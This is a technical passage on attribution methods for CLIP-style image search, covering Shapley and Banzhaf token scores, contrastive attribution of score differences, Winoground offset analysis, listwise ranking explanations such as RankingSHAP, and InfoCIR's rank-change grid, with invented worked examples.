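Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, which is 0.12 for "cat kitten kitty". The three Banzhaf values add up to only 0.09, but the Banzhaf method allows a choice of p, the probability of keeping each of the other words. As p approaches 1, the result approaches that of plain deletion. As p approaches 0, it approaches the score of the word on its own minus the score of the empty text. For "cat kitten kitty", each word gets 0.059 at p = 0.3 and 0.011 at p = 0.7. Baniecki and colleagues like this flexibility because a p above 0.5 favours inputs with little removed, which are more like the encoder's training data.

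Exact values for the six-word mug query need 2⁶ = 64 text encodings, again shared by all images. A text of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsets, so a program has to sample. Baniecki and colleagues draw random subsets and fit a simple model to the scores, with one term e_i for each token and one term e_ij for each pair. The value of a single token is then

e_i + p Σ_j e_ij

For "kitty cat", each word's own term is 0.12 and the pair's term is 0.28 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.15 = −0.11. At p = 0.5, each word's value is 0.12 − 0.055 = 0.065, the same as before. The negative pair term shows that the words are redundant, which two equal bars of 0.065 would not show. In the full method, the image patches are players too, so a word's value is also an average over partly masked images and can differ from its value for the intact picture that the user sees.

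### From token scores to bars

A chart usually shows words, but encoders often split them into pieces. In an example from Zur and colleagues, the guitar model "stratocaster" becomes "strato" and "caster". Paiss and colleagues give a word the highest score among its pieces, and Nam and colleagues give it the average. For integrated gradients, only adding up the pieces' scores preserves the total. Suppose the two pieces score 0.03 and 0.01, and "guitar" scores 0.025. Then "stratocaster" matters more than "guitar" by the highest score (0.03) or the sum (0.04), but less by the average (0.02).

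The bars also depend on the baseline. If the "empty" text for the cat photo scored 0.20 instead of 0.15, the Shapley values of "kitty" and "cat" would each fall from 0.065 to 0.04, even though the model and query were the same. Baniecki and colleagues checked that their empty text scores about the same however many tokens they mask. This removes one source of variation, but it doesn't make their empty text the right one. Plain deletion doesn't use an empty text.

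Clipping negative scores to zero hides evidence against a match in bars, as it does in overlays, so "wooden" can look as neutral as "a" for the mug on the steel counter. Signed scores are also difficult to interpret, because the sign depends on what the method measures. Zur and colleagues trained CLIP to prefer descriptions, which replace an image for someone who can't see it, over captions, which add to it. In the trained model, the words "jimi hendrix" have positive scores for a photo of the guitarist. The same words have negative scores when Zur and colleagues count only the influence that passes through the part of the network they had trained to separate descriptions from captions. Both scores can be right, because the name fits the picture but is more typical of a caption.

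Many tools then rescale the bars to sum to one. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) does this in charts that compare CLIP before and after extra training on captions with correct and incorrect numbers. The number word's share rises clearly after training, but a word's share can rise even when its own score stays the same. If "four" scores 0.02 and the other words together score 0.18, its share is 10%. If the others fall to 0.08, its share doubles to 20%. Better evidence that the extra training worked comes from a test with 540 images, where the smaller of the two CLIP models went from choosing the right number 32% of the time to 76%.

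### When a bar carries another word's meaning

In CLIP's text encoder, each token can use information from only itself and earlier tokens. In "red mug", the vector at "mug" therefore probably contains some information about "red" after a few layers. A method that computes its scores from the upper layers measures the influence of a position, but the viewer takes it for the influence of the word shown there. CLIP4DM, for example, uses layers 10 to 12 of the smaller model's text encoder, after nine layers have mixed information between tokens.

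The order of the words therefore matters. In "red mug on a wooden table", the position of "table" can include information from the entire query, but the position of "red" can't include any from the words after it. In "wooden table with a red mug", "red" could include information from "table" but not the reverse, so the bars could shift even if the image fitted both queries equally well.

The attention rule of Chefer and colleagues reduces the problem by passing credit back through the layers, so that "red" gets some credit for the information that moved from it to "mug". But the rule tracks only how much attention flowed between positions, not what information moved with it.

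Integrated gradients, deletion and Shapley values intervene before the first layer or block a token in every layer, so each bar measures the influence of the word the user typed. That influence includes the word's effect on other words. Deleting "hot" from "hot dog" removes "hot" and also changes the meaning of "dog", and the bar for "hot" includes both effects.

### Finding words that don't fit the image

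The most thorough practical test of signed token scores comes from CLIP4DM, which Nam and colleagues tried on five image-text datasets in which some words are wrong. FOIL and nocaps-FOIL replace one object in a caption with a similar one, such as a car with a bicycle, and the method must identify the incorrect word. HAT contains captions written by AI models. SeeTRUE-Feedback and Rich-HF include AI-generated images that don't follow their prompts. The table gives results for the larger of the two CLIP models they used.

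| Collection | Measure | CLIP4DM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | wrong word found | 83.6% | 79.0% (CHAIR) |
| nocaps-FOIL | wrong word found | 71.6% | 45.2% (ALOHa) |
| HAT | a wrong object found | 34.8% | 20.3% (ALOHa) |
| SeeTRUE-Feedback | agreement with human label | 0.660 | 0.560 (MiniGPT-v2), 0.785 (PaLI 17B, fine-tuned) |
| Rich-HF | F1 | 0.427 | 0.344 (ALOHa), 0.439 (fine-tuned model) |

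CLIP4DM doesn't need the extra information, such as object labels or reference captions, that the earlier detectors CHAIR and ALOHa require. It is also about 44 times as fast as ALOHa. The chatbot-style models in the comparison, such as MiniGPT-v2, date from 2023, so the table doesn't show how CLIP4DM compares with current ones.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged words that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that the method flags. Both depend heavily on the cut-off for a "negative" score. On Rich-HF, a cut-off of −0.00001 gives a precision of 37% and a recall of 52%. At −0.00005, precision rises to 49% and recall falls to 23%. Zero does not obviously separate the wrong words from the rest.

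The method is weakest on adjectives and numbers, which often distinguish two similar search results. Its recall on Rich-HF is 34% for nouns, 19% for adjectives and 8% for numbers. If image B showed the wrong kind of surface, a user would often see nothing unusual at "wooden". The method can also raise false alarms. When the test requires it to pick a word from a correct caption about a clock on a building, it picks the full stop.

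Nam and colleagues also tried deletion on nocaps-FOIL, flagging the word whose removal raised the score most. This identified the incorrect word 56.6% of the time, against 71.6% for CLIP4DM. (Their text calls deletion superior, but their figures show the reverse.) CLIP4DM agrees more often with people about which word is wrong, which is what an error detector needs, but this is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. It doesn't show that CLIP4DM explains the score better, because deletion measures exactly how CLIP's score changes when a word is removed. When deletion misses the incorrect word, removing some other word really does raise the score more.

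The word scores can also improve the overall score for how well an image and text match. Nam and colleagues add up the scores of the flagged words and multiply the sum by one minus the similarity score. On Rich-HF, this raises the rank correlation with human ratings of the match to 0.433, from 0.085 for the similarity score alone.

### Concrete and abstract words

Researchers have used token scores in several studies to examine which kinds of words CLIP relies on. In 2022, Paiss and colleagues averaged attention relevance over the matching pairs in the MS COCO validation set and found that nouns scored far higher than adjectives or prepositions. They also found cases where CLIP neglected one noun in favor of another. For example, when an image generator used CLIP to pick its starting images for "a photo of a strawberry muffin", all the images picked showed strawberries, and the relevance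 for "muffin" was low. When Paiss and colleagues added the relevance of neglected nouns to the selection score, the generator produced images that fitted such prompts better.

Two later studies compared token scores with ratings by people. Concreteness ratings measure how clearly a word refers to something one can perceive, and imageability ratings measure how easily it brings a picture to mind. In 2024, Zur and colleagues computed integrated gradients for 100 captions and 100 descriptions, which contained 420 different tokens. For unmodified CLIP, the scores correlated only weakly with concreteness (0.20) and imageability (0.16). A correlation of 0.20 means that concreteness accounts for about 4% of the variation in the scores. After training CLIP to prefer descriptions, they found correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, but with margins of error of about 0.08.

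Zhao and colleagues found a much stronger link between a word's concreteness and its influence. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in the MS COCO validation captions, rescaled the Grad-ECLIP scores in each caption so that the highest was 1, and averaged each word's score over its captions. Concreteness accounted for 32% of the variation in these averages, a correlation of about 0.57.

The two results are compatible. Averaging over many captions removes most of the variation between individual images, so a moderate tendency looks stronger. Zhao and colleagues also used only positive scores, while Zur and colleagues used signed ones. Reading a single chart is closer to the setting of Zur and colleagues, where a word's concreteness predicts very little about the height of its bar.

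Concrete words might score higher because they appeared more often in CLIP's training data. Zhao and colleagues checked this and found no obvious relationship between a word's importance and its frequency. But CLIP's training texts are not public, so they counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages rather than image captions. A word like "frisbee" is probably much more common in captions than on web pages, so the check doesn't rule out the explanation. Grammar may also explain part of the result, since many of the most frequent words in captions, like "of" and "with", are abstract and describe little in any picture.

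## Why can the most influential word leave the ranking unchanged?

The longest bar in a token influence chart marks the word that raises an image's score the most. If that word raises every other image's score by the same amount, deleting it lowers all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The invented scores below illustrate this for the query "red mug on a wooden table". As before, A shows the red mug on wood, B the red mug on steel, and C the blue mug on wood.

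| Query | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full query | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | A, B, C |
| Without "mug" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | A, B, C |
| Without "wooden" | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 | B, A, C |
| Without "red" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.285 | C, A, B |

Deleting "mug" lowers every image's score by 0.05, the largest fall in the table, but the order stays the same because all the scores fall equally. "Wooden" adds only 0.02 to A's score and nothing to B's, but A leads B by 0.01, so deleting the word puts B first. "Red" adds 0.03 to the scores of A and B and lowers C's by 0.005, so deleting it moves C from last to first.

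The deletion chart for A would show bars of 0.05 for "mug", 0.03 for "red" and 0.02 for "wooden". Of these three words, only "wooden", which has the shortest bar, separates the two images, but someone who wants to know why A beat B would naturally start with the longest bar.

### The score difference

Let q be the query vector and v_A and v_B the image vectors, all scaled to length 1. The score difference is then

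s_A − s_B = q · v_A − q · v_B = q · (v_A − v_B)

Image A ranks above image B when its lead, q · (v_A − v_B), is positive, where q is the query vector and v_A and v_B are the image vectors. If deleting a word turns q into q′, the lead shrinks by (q − q′) · (v_A − v_B). The deletion can therefore move the query vector a long way without changing the lead, if the movement is at right angles to v_A − v_B.

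The length of the query vector does not affect the order either. The cosine formula divides every image's score by this length. An engine that skipped the division would get different scores but the same ranks, because every score would be multiplied by the same positive number. (Image vectors differ in length, so skipping the division by their lengths would move images with long vectors up.) A token chart based on scores not divided by query length can therefore also mislead, because a word that made the query vector 10% longer without changing its direction would raise every positive score by 10% without changing the order.

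"Mug" adds a similar amount to all three scores because all three images contain a mug. Suppose the collection also holds image D, a red bowl on a wooden table, which scores 0.27 with the full query and 0.275 without "mug". Deleting "mug" would then lift D from fourth place to first. So "mug" may well be why the top three results are all mugs, even though it doesn't affect their order.

Images near the top of a real list often share their broad content in this way. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave each image in a COCO test set the caption of a similar image and evaluated 22 models against the new pairs. For the new captions that two annotators both judged wrong, the median model's neighbourhood agreement fell only from 0.256 to 0.197. This measure is the share of an image's 50 nearest neighbours whose captions are also neighbours of its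 own caption. Recall at 1 fell from 56% to 2.5%. The models still placed the wrong captions in roughly the right neighbourhood, but first place depended on details that the similar scenes did not share.

### Attributing the difference

The remedy is to explain s_A − s_B instead of s_A. This is contrastive attribution. For deletion, a word's contrastive score is A's lead with the full query minus A's lead without the word:

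| Word | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| wooden | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Lead with the full query | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Deleting a word reverses the order of a pair when the word's number is larger than the lead at the bottom of the column. Deleting "wooden" reverses A and B, and deleting "red" reverses the other two pairs. The negative entry means that "wooden" raises C's score relative to B's, so B's lead over C would grow without it.

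Each entry is also the word's bar for one image minus its bar for the other. The same subtraction works for gradient times input, integrated gradients, and Shapley and Banzhaf values, because they are all linear, which means that subtracting the attributions for two scores gives the attribution for the difference between the scores. Both charts must use the same query and the same baseline input. With integrated gradients, the differences between the bars then add up to A's lead for the query minus its lead for the empty text. If the empty text scored 0.004 higher with A than with B, the differences would account for 0.006 of A's 0.01 lead.

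Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to models that predict the next word. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word of the prompt, "from". That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" have the same ending. "Dog" stands out when the method explains why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" stands out when the alternative is "walking". Much like "mug", "from" supports all the plausible candidates.

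To test this more widely, Yin and Neubig used sentences where a grammatical rule determines the right word, such as "themselves" after "teenagers". In both models they tried, contrastive scores were better than ordinary scores for identifying the word that the rule depends on. This suggests that the explanations are sensible, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful, since a model could choose the right word for some other reason.

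Subtraction may look like just one of many ways to compare two charts. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, proved that it is the only one that meets three conditions. They worked with networks of arguments that support or attack each other, but the reasoning carries over to images:

- Swapping the two images reverses the sign of every word's score.
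- If a word has no influence on the second image, its contrastive score equals its ordinary score for the first.
- The scores for A over B and B over C add up to those for A over C.

The proof uses a third item that the word doesn't affect, such as a blank image E. The score of "wooden" for A over E must equal its ordinary score for A, which is 0.02. Its score for E over B must be minus its ordinary score for B, which is 0. By the third condition, its score for A over B is the sum of these two scores, 0.02 − 0 = 0.02.

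### Why finished charts can't simply be subtracted

Many tools process the scores before drawing them, so subtracting the drawn scores gives the wrong difference. For example, "red" scores 0.03 for A and −0.005 for C. If a tool clips negative scores to zero, the difference is 0.03, which equals A's lead and so predicts a tie without "red". The true difference is 0.035, so C wins by 0.005 when "red" is removed.

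Rescaling the scores makes the comparison even more misleading. Suppose a tool makes the bars for "mug", "red" and "wooden" sum to 100%. For A they become 50%, 30% and 20%. For B, where "wooden" adds nothing, they become 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. Subtracting B's percentages from A's gives −12.5 points for "mug" and −7.5 points for "red", which suggests that both words helped B against A even though neither did.

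Some methods also reduce each word's gradient to a single number by adding the absolute values of its entries. Suppose a word's gradient is (0.03, −0.01) for A and (−0.01, 0.03) for B. Both sums are 0.04, so subtracting one from the other gives zero, although the gradients point in very different directions. Yin and Neubig subtract the gradients first and then add the absolute values, which gives 0.08 here.

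Taking the difference between the two images' scores before clipping would also work for most of the methods that clip. The attention rule of Chefer and colleagues clips inside every layer, so two finished charts are not enough to recover a contrast. Applying the rule to the gradient of s_A − s_B from the start gives bars that show which tokens support A over B, and a second run with the images swapped shows which support B over A. In Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, the loosened attention weights on the text side depend only on the query. Two of its token charts could therefore be subtracted directly if the method skipped the final clipping.

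In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) project a text classifier's internal representation so that only the features separating two possible decisions remain. In a dual encoder with two candidate images, the corresponding projection would keep only the query vector's component along v_A − v_B.

### Two images share no pixels

A and B share the query, so their token charts can be subtracted. Subtracting their image overlays patch by patch compares unrelated things, because the top left patch may show a wall in A and a mug handle in B.

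Attributing the score difference, s_A − s_B, doesn't solve this. B's score doesn't depend on A's pixels, so changing a patch of A changes the difference by exactly as much as it changes s_A. The contrastive map of A is therefore the same as A's ordinary overlay, whichever image A is compared with, and the contrastive map of B is B's ordinary overlay with the signs reversed.

Suppose blocking the mug lowers each image's score by 0.09, blocking the table lowers image A's score by 0.03, and blocking the counter lowers image B's score by 0.02. The mugs' effects cancel, and the surfaces leave a difference of 0.01 in A's favor. To see this, a viewer has to compare the two mugs and then the two surfaces. The overlays also have to show units of the score, without the usual rescaling of each image to its own range.

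Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) faced a related problem in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* when explaining why a model rates two images as similar. Their methods produce two maps per comparison, so they had to adapt the standard heatmap tests to score pairs.

A single contrastive overlay is possible in the reverse case, when one image is compared with two labels or captions. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and point out that most overlays address only the first question. Both classes are scored on the same pixels, so one map can show which pixels favour each class. *Flow-CLIP* (2026), a method for matching images with captions, comes close to this by mapping patch support for each of two competing captions and printing the score margins next to the maps. The margins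 are necessary because each map shows only which patches lie above or below that map's own average, not which caption scored higher overall.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) measured how much evidence cancels when two of an image classifier's class scores are compared. They broke the network's late features for each class into ten recurring visual "concepts" and applied integrated gradients to the difference between the two scores. For beagles against English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference. One concept that ranked high for "beagle" in general hardly mattered to the choice between the two breeds, and another favoured the foxhound. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly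 favoured the beagle.

They also tested the contrastive scores by removing concepts and measuring how much the difference between the two classes' scores changed. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing concepts with high contrastive scores changed the difference more than removing random concepts did. The contrastive scores' advantage over the ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class.

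Concepts might also make it possible to compare A and B even though the two images share no pixels. If a program described both with the same list of concepts, such as "mug" and "wood grain", it could subtract one image's contributions from the other's, concept by concept. Visser and colleagues compare two classes on one image, so this remains untested for two images. It would work only if the concepts mean the same thing in both.

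### When one image wins both searches

"Mug" cancels out in the mug table because it adds exactly the same amount to both photos, which will seldom happen in practice. If the mug in B were larger or sharper, the word might add 0.08 to B and 0.05 to A. That 0.03 advantage for B would outweigh the 0.02 advantage that "wooden" gives A.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how often content shared by two captions decides which image wins. They used Winoground, a set of 400 test items. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in different roles, such as people falling on leaves and leaves falling on people. The usual results are three pass rates:

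- Text Score counts the items where each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other.
- Image Score counts those where each caption scores higher with its own image, which amounts to two small image searches with two candidates each.
- Group Score counts the items that pass both tests.

The CLIP model ViT-B/32 has a Text Score of 31%, an Image Score of 11.25% and a Group Score of 9%. It is much worse at choosing images than at choosing captions, although both tests use the same four similarity scores.

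To find out why, Anudeep and Poddar split each image's scores into two parts. For image i, let a_i be the average of its scores with the two captions, and b_i half of its score with caption 0 minus its score with caption 1. The margins by which captions 0 and 1 pick their own images are then

s₀₀ − s₁₀ = (a₀ − a₁) + (b₀ − b₁)

s₁₁ − s₀₁ = −(a₀ − a₁) + (b₀ − b₁)

where the first index is the image and the second the caption. The term a₀ − a₁ is the shared-content offset. It favours whichever image lies closer to what the captions have in common, so it helps one search and hurts the other by the same amount. The term b₀ − b₁ is the caption contrast, which depends on how the captions differ. Both searches succeed only if the contrast is larger than the offset, ignoring the offset's sign.

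Here is an invented example:

| Image | "a mug on a book" | "a book on a mug" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on book | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.295 |
| Book on mug | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.265 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes the text test. The contrast is 0.005 − (−0.005) = 0.01 and the offset is 0.03. The first search succeeds by 0.04, and the second fails by 0.02 because the image of the mug on the book scores higher there too. Perhaps its mug and book are easier to recognise.

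ViT-B/32 failed the image test on 355 of the 400 items. In 213 of these failures (60%), the contrast pointed in the right direction but did not exceed the offset, so the offset alone caused the failure. Across five CLIP and SigLIP models, this share ranged from 60% to 64%.

These figures should be read with some caution because a contrast can point the right way by luck. If the contrast were pure noise and the offsets were large, about half of the failures would still land in this group. Over all 400 items, the contrast pointed the right way 64.5% of the time, which is modestly better than guessing.

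Anudeep and Poddar then removed the offset. They averaged the two caption vectors, scaled the average m to length 1, and subtracted from each image vector the part that points along it:

v′ = v − (v · m) m

After rescaling v′ to length 1, they compared it with the captions as before. This step never changes which caption an image scores higher with, because the average of two vectors of equal length is at right angles to their difference. But it removes the offset, and the Group Score of ViT-B/32 rose from 9% to 31%. They prove that the new Group Score always equals the old Text Score. The five models gained 21 to 27 percentage points, and gains were similar on ColorSwap, where the captions swap colours between objects.

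The correction also makes the group test easier to pass by chance. Anudeep and Poddar calculate that random scores would pass 17% of the time before the correction and 25% of the time after it. ViT-B/32 therefore went from well below chance to six points above it. This fits their claim that the offset was hiding correct preferences, but the small margin above chance also shows that there were few to uncover.

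A search engine can't apply the correction directly, because the correction requires the competing caption and a user types only one query. Substitutes for the missing caption mostly failed. Removing the average of an unrelated caption pair lowered the Group Score to 7%, and removing a prompt made of the caption's nouns lowered it to 7.25%. Using the average of the two captions that scored highest with each image raised it to 14.5%, but using sixteen captions lowered it to 8.75%, slightly below the starting score.

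The guarantee also holds only for two images and two captions. With three of each, a caption can still retrieve the wrong image after a similar correction, even if every image scores highest with its own caption. The split is still practical for diagnosing one pair of results. A developer who wonders why B beat A could write a caption for B, such as "red mug on a steel counter", and compute the offset and contrast from four scores.

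### Explaining a whole list

Research on explaining the order of results has a longer history in text search than in text-image search. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) groups the methods by what they explain. Pointwise methods explain one document's score, pairwise methods explain why one document ranks above another, and listwise methods explain the order of the top results together. Saliency overlays and ordinary token charts are pointwise.

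EXS (Singh, 2018), built for news search, was an early system with pairwise explanations. To explain why document A ranks above B, it deletes random words from A, up to 2,000 times, and records whether the altered version still scores higher than B. It then fits a simple linear model to these results to estimate which words keep A above B. For the query "rail strikes", the words that put one Associated Press story above another were "railway" and "union". EXS uses B's score only as a threshold, so its chart can't show what B's words contributed.

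Pairwise explanations can also miss changes involving other captions in the list. In one example in *Flow-CLIP*, the correct caption's margin over a chosen wrong caption improved, but its rank fell from third to fourth because another caption overtook it.

A listwise method looks for one set of word weights that reproduces the whole order. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) changes word counts in all the documents, ranks them again, and fits a linear model to the new orders. Kendall's tau measures how well the weights rebuild the original ranking of ten documents. It is the share of document pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

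| Explanation | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Average of pointwise explanations | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Weighted pairwise explanations | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Explanations of the order beat averaged explanations of scores, but they put only about 74% of pairs in the right order (a tau of 0.47), compared with 70% for the averaged ones. The test covered just 50 queries.

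In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) give probably the clearest demonstration of the "mug" problem outside image search. They wrote a small formula that ranks job applicants and multiplies by 0.1 the score of nearly anyone who misses the minimum requirements. Then they ranked a group in which everyone met the requirements. Under ordinary Shapley values, the requirements still came out as important because each applicant's score depended on them, but RankingSHAP gave them a value near zero.

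RankingSHAP gets this result by changing what the Shapley formula measures. It masks a feature in all the candidates, ranks them again, and replaces the score with Kendall's tau between the new and original orders. The measure can be limited to the top k results or to the position of a single item. On a standard dataset with 136 features per document, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.7 ranks from their reference positions, compared with 24 for averaged pointwise values. The comparison favored RankingSHAP, because the reference positions came from a much larger estimate of the same quantity that it approximates.

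*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) instead proposes measuring the quality of the order with NDCG, which gives relevant results more credit the higher they appear. If people have labelled the relevant documents, a feature's value shows how much that feature improves the ranking. Without labels, RankSHAP can infer relevance from the ranker's own scores, and the values again explain the order that the model produced.

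The choice of measure matters even for the mug query. For simplicity, the table is based on deleting one word at a time, whereas the real methods average over many combinations of words. It also assumes that only image A is relevant.

| Deleted word | Average fall in score | Fall in Kendall's tau | Fall in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0.018 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| wooden | 0.013 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

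"Red" matters twice as much as "wooden" by tau, because deleting it reverses two pairs instead of one. The two words matter equally by NDCG, because deleting either drops A to second place. Both measures change only when the order changes, so a word whose deletion cut A's lead from 0.01 to 0.001 would get zero, though it had nearly changed the order. A tool that reports listwise values should probably also show the score differences, which would reveal such cases.

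Singh named search across text and images as future work in 2018, but the published tests of EXS, Rank-LIME, RankingSHAP and RankSHAP all use text documents or tables of features. Extending RankingSHAP to image search looks simple for query words, because it needs an input that it can mask for all candidates at once, and the query is one. Exact values for the six-word mug query would take the same 64 text encodings as the Shapley values for a single image, plus a new ranking of the stored images for each encoding.

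## What does a rank-change view show?

Listwise methods such as RankingSHAP condense many edited searches into one number per word. A rank-change view shows the edited searches one at a time. The rank of image A is

rank(A) = 1 + number of images j with s_j > s_A

where s_j is the similarity score of image j. Editing the query can change every score. A gains a place for each image it overtakes and loses one for each image that overtakes it, and each of these events is a score difference changing sign. The view gives only the net result, so a gain of 10 places could mean that A overtook 10 images, or that it overtook 50 while 40 others overtook A.

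### From a marked image to a coloured grid

InfoCIR does composed image retrieval, in which the query is a reference image plus a text that describes a change. *iSEARLE* (Agnolucci, Baldrati and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two become one query. The method starts with a random vector, S*, that CLIP's text encoder can read as if it were a word, and adjusts it until the text "a photo of S*" is close to the image in CLIP's shared space. A second training goal uses phrases written by a GPT model to make this pseudo-word work in ordinary sentences. Because this search is slow, a small network learns to produce the vector in one step. The full query is "a photo of S* that", followed by the user's text.

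After the first search, the user marks one or more results as ideal. A language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, generates new texts based on the reference image, the old text and the marked images. For "a red apple", the suggestions in the usage scenario are "ripe apple", "crimson apple" and "dark red fruit". InfoCIR runs each suggestion as a new search and adds a row for it to the grid. Every row has the same columns, which are the top images from the first search, including the marked ones.

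Dravilas and colleagues make the bar chart by computing the gradient of the similarity score between a rewritten query and the marked image with respect to each input token. Each bar shows the magnitude of the gradient for one token. They adapt Grad-ECLIP to make the overlay.

The workflow needs at least one image worth marking in the first results. Otherwise, the user has to rewrite the text by hand until one appears. Dravilas and colleagues also warn that the suggestions may fit the marked image too closely and exclude other good results, and that the language model sometimes invents attributes. The researchers rely on the grid to show which suggestions don't work.

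Keeping the columns fixed makes the rows easy to compare, but it also biases the grid towards losses, which are shown in red. The ten images that start in places 1 to 10 already hold the ten best places, so their gains and losses can't add up to more than zero. Suppose a rewrite brings in five excellent new images at the top and leaves the old ten in the same order below them. The search has improved, but every cell in that row shows a loss of five places, and the five new images have no cells.

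### Does the bar chart cover the reference image?

The gradient calculation starts from the whole composed query, so the chart could include a bar for the pseudo-word. Dravilas and colleagues describe the chart as showing which words of the rewritten text matter most, but they don't say whether it includes the pseudo-word. If it doesn't, the chart leaves out everything the reference image contributes to the query. That would be a serious gap, because InfoCIR is meant to diagnose failures such as a search returning green apples when the reference photo outweighs the word "red".

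The overlay on the reference image can show that the apple matters more than the background, but not whether the photo as a whole matters more than the text.

A more direct test is to remove one part of the query and search again. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for eleven embedding models on four test sets. The text-only search replaced the reference image with a black one, and the image-only search left out the text. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the larger Qwen3-VL-Embedding model placed a correct image in the top ten.

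| Test set | Image and text | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR (everyday scenes) | 70.1 | 46.6 | 18.2 |
| FashionIQ (clothing) | 32.6 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| LaSCo (COCO photos) | 13.3 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| CIRCO (COCO photos) | 86.4 | 20.9 | 25.9 |

On LaSCo, the text alone does nearly as well as the full query, while on CIRCO neither the text nor the image works well alone. Agnolucci and colleagues built CIRCO partly because many CIRR queries make little use of the reference image. For 83.6% of the CIRR queries, at least one of the eleven models could solve the query from the text or the image alone.

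Even if a query works from the text alone, the model may have used the image when it had both. The comparison is still informative for a single search, and it takes little effort. An InfoCIR user could run "a photo of S*" and "a photo of a red apple" as two extra rows of the grid. If the first returned nearly the same images as the full query, the typed words would have had little effect on the ranking, even if their bars were tall.

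### Which word moved the image?

The marked apple moves from rank 12 to rank 2 after the text is rewritten. Only the text changed, while the model and the collection stayed the same, so the rewrite caused the move. This conclusion has more direct support than any overlay or gradient bar in the other panels because it doesn't depend on a baseline input, on clipping or on treating a curved function as a straight line.

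Dravilas and colleagues want more than this from the grid. They pair its rows with token bars, "closing the causality loop between what moved and which word caused the move". The bars can't support that conclusion, partly because a rewrite often changes several words at once. Going from "red apple" to "dark red fruit" adds one word and replaces another. To separate the two changes, a user would need the searches in between. In this invented example, the lead is the marked image's score minus the score of a rival that originally ranked above it:

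| Text | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|
| red apple | −0.010 |
| dark red apple | +0.015 |
| red fruit | −0.020 |
| dark red fruit | +0.005 |

The rewrite puts the marked image ahead, but only "dark" helps, and "fruit" sets it back by 0.010. A grid with only the first and last texts would show the image moving ahead, and the user would probably keep both changes. The bars for "dark red fruit" might be tallest at "red", which is in both texts and so didn't change. A word that the rewrite removed has no bar in the new chart.

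Gradients also describe tiny changes to a word's vector, whereas a rewrite replaces the whole vector. If x is the old word's vector, x′ the new one's and g the gradient, the estimated change in the score is

g · (x′ − x)

Suppose g for "red" is (0.03, −0.04), which has a length of 0.05. Three replacements move the vector by (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The estimated changes are +0.05, 0 and −0.05. InfoCIR draws only the length of the gradient, so the bar is the same whether a replacement helps, does nothing or hurts. Even with the direction included, the estimate may be poor, because the distance from "red" to "crimson" isn't tiny.

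The last obstacle is that the bars show each word's influence on the marked image's score, while the grid shows the image's rank. A word can have a tall bar even if deleting it changes no image's rank, as with "mug" in the earlier deletion table. Using gradients of the score difference between the marked image and a rival would remove this obstacle, but not the other two.

When a user tries several rewrites and keeps the best, chance alone can also produce a gain. If three rewrites each had an independent 50% chance of lifting the marked image, at least one would do so 88% of the time. The gain would be real, and it could satisfy a user who only wanted to find that image, but it would be weak evidence for a general lesson such as "CLIP understands 'crimson' better than 'red'".

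### Places are an uneven unit

A gain of ten places sounds five times as large as a gain of two. But the number of places depends on how many other images have scores in the range that the image crosses. Imagine a large collection in which an edit raises the scores of two images by the same amount and leaves all the others unchanged:

| Image | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after | Places gained |
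|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.300 | 0.310 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 0.200 | 0.210 | 1,250 | 850 | 400 |

The edit had the same effect on both scores, but P passes only two images because few score around 0.300, while Q passes 400 because hundreds score around 0.200. A colour scale based on places would therefore make Q's cell far more intense. The scale is also lopsided near the top, where an image in second place can gain only one place but lose thousands.

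Adding images to the collection changes ranks without changing any existing score. In the mug example, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.30. If a photographer uploads 20 more shots of the mug in A, all scoring between 0.30 and 0.31, B falls from rank 2 to rank 22. If the query is then changed to "red mug on a steel counter", which puts B first, the grid shows B gaining 21 places. Before the upload, it would have shown a gain of one place for the same edit, even though the scores of A and B are the same in both cases.

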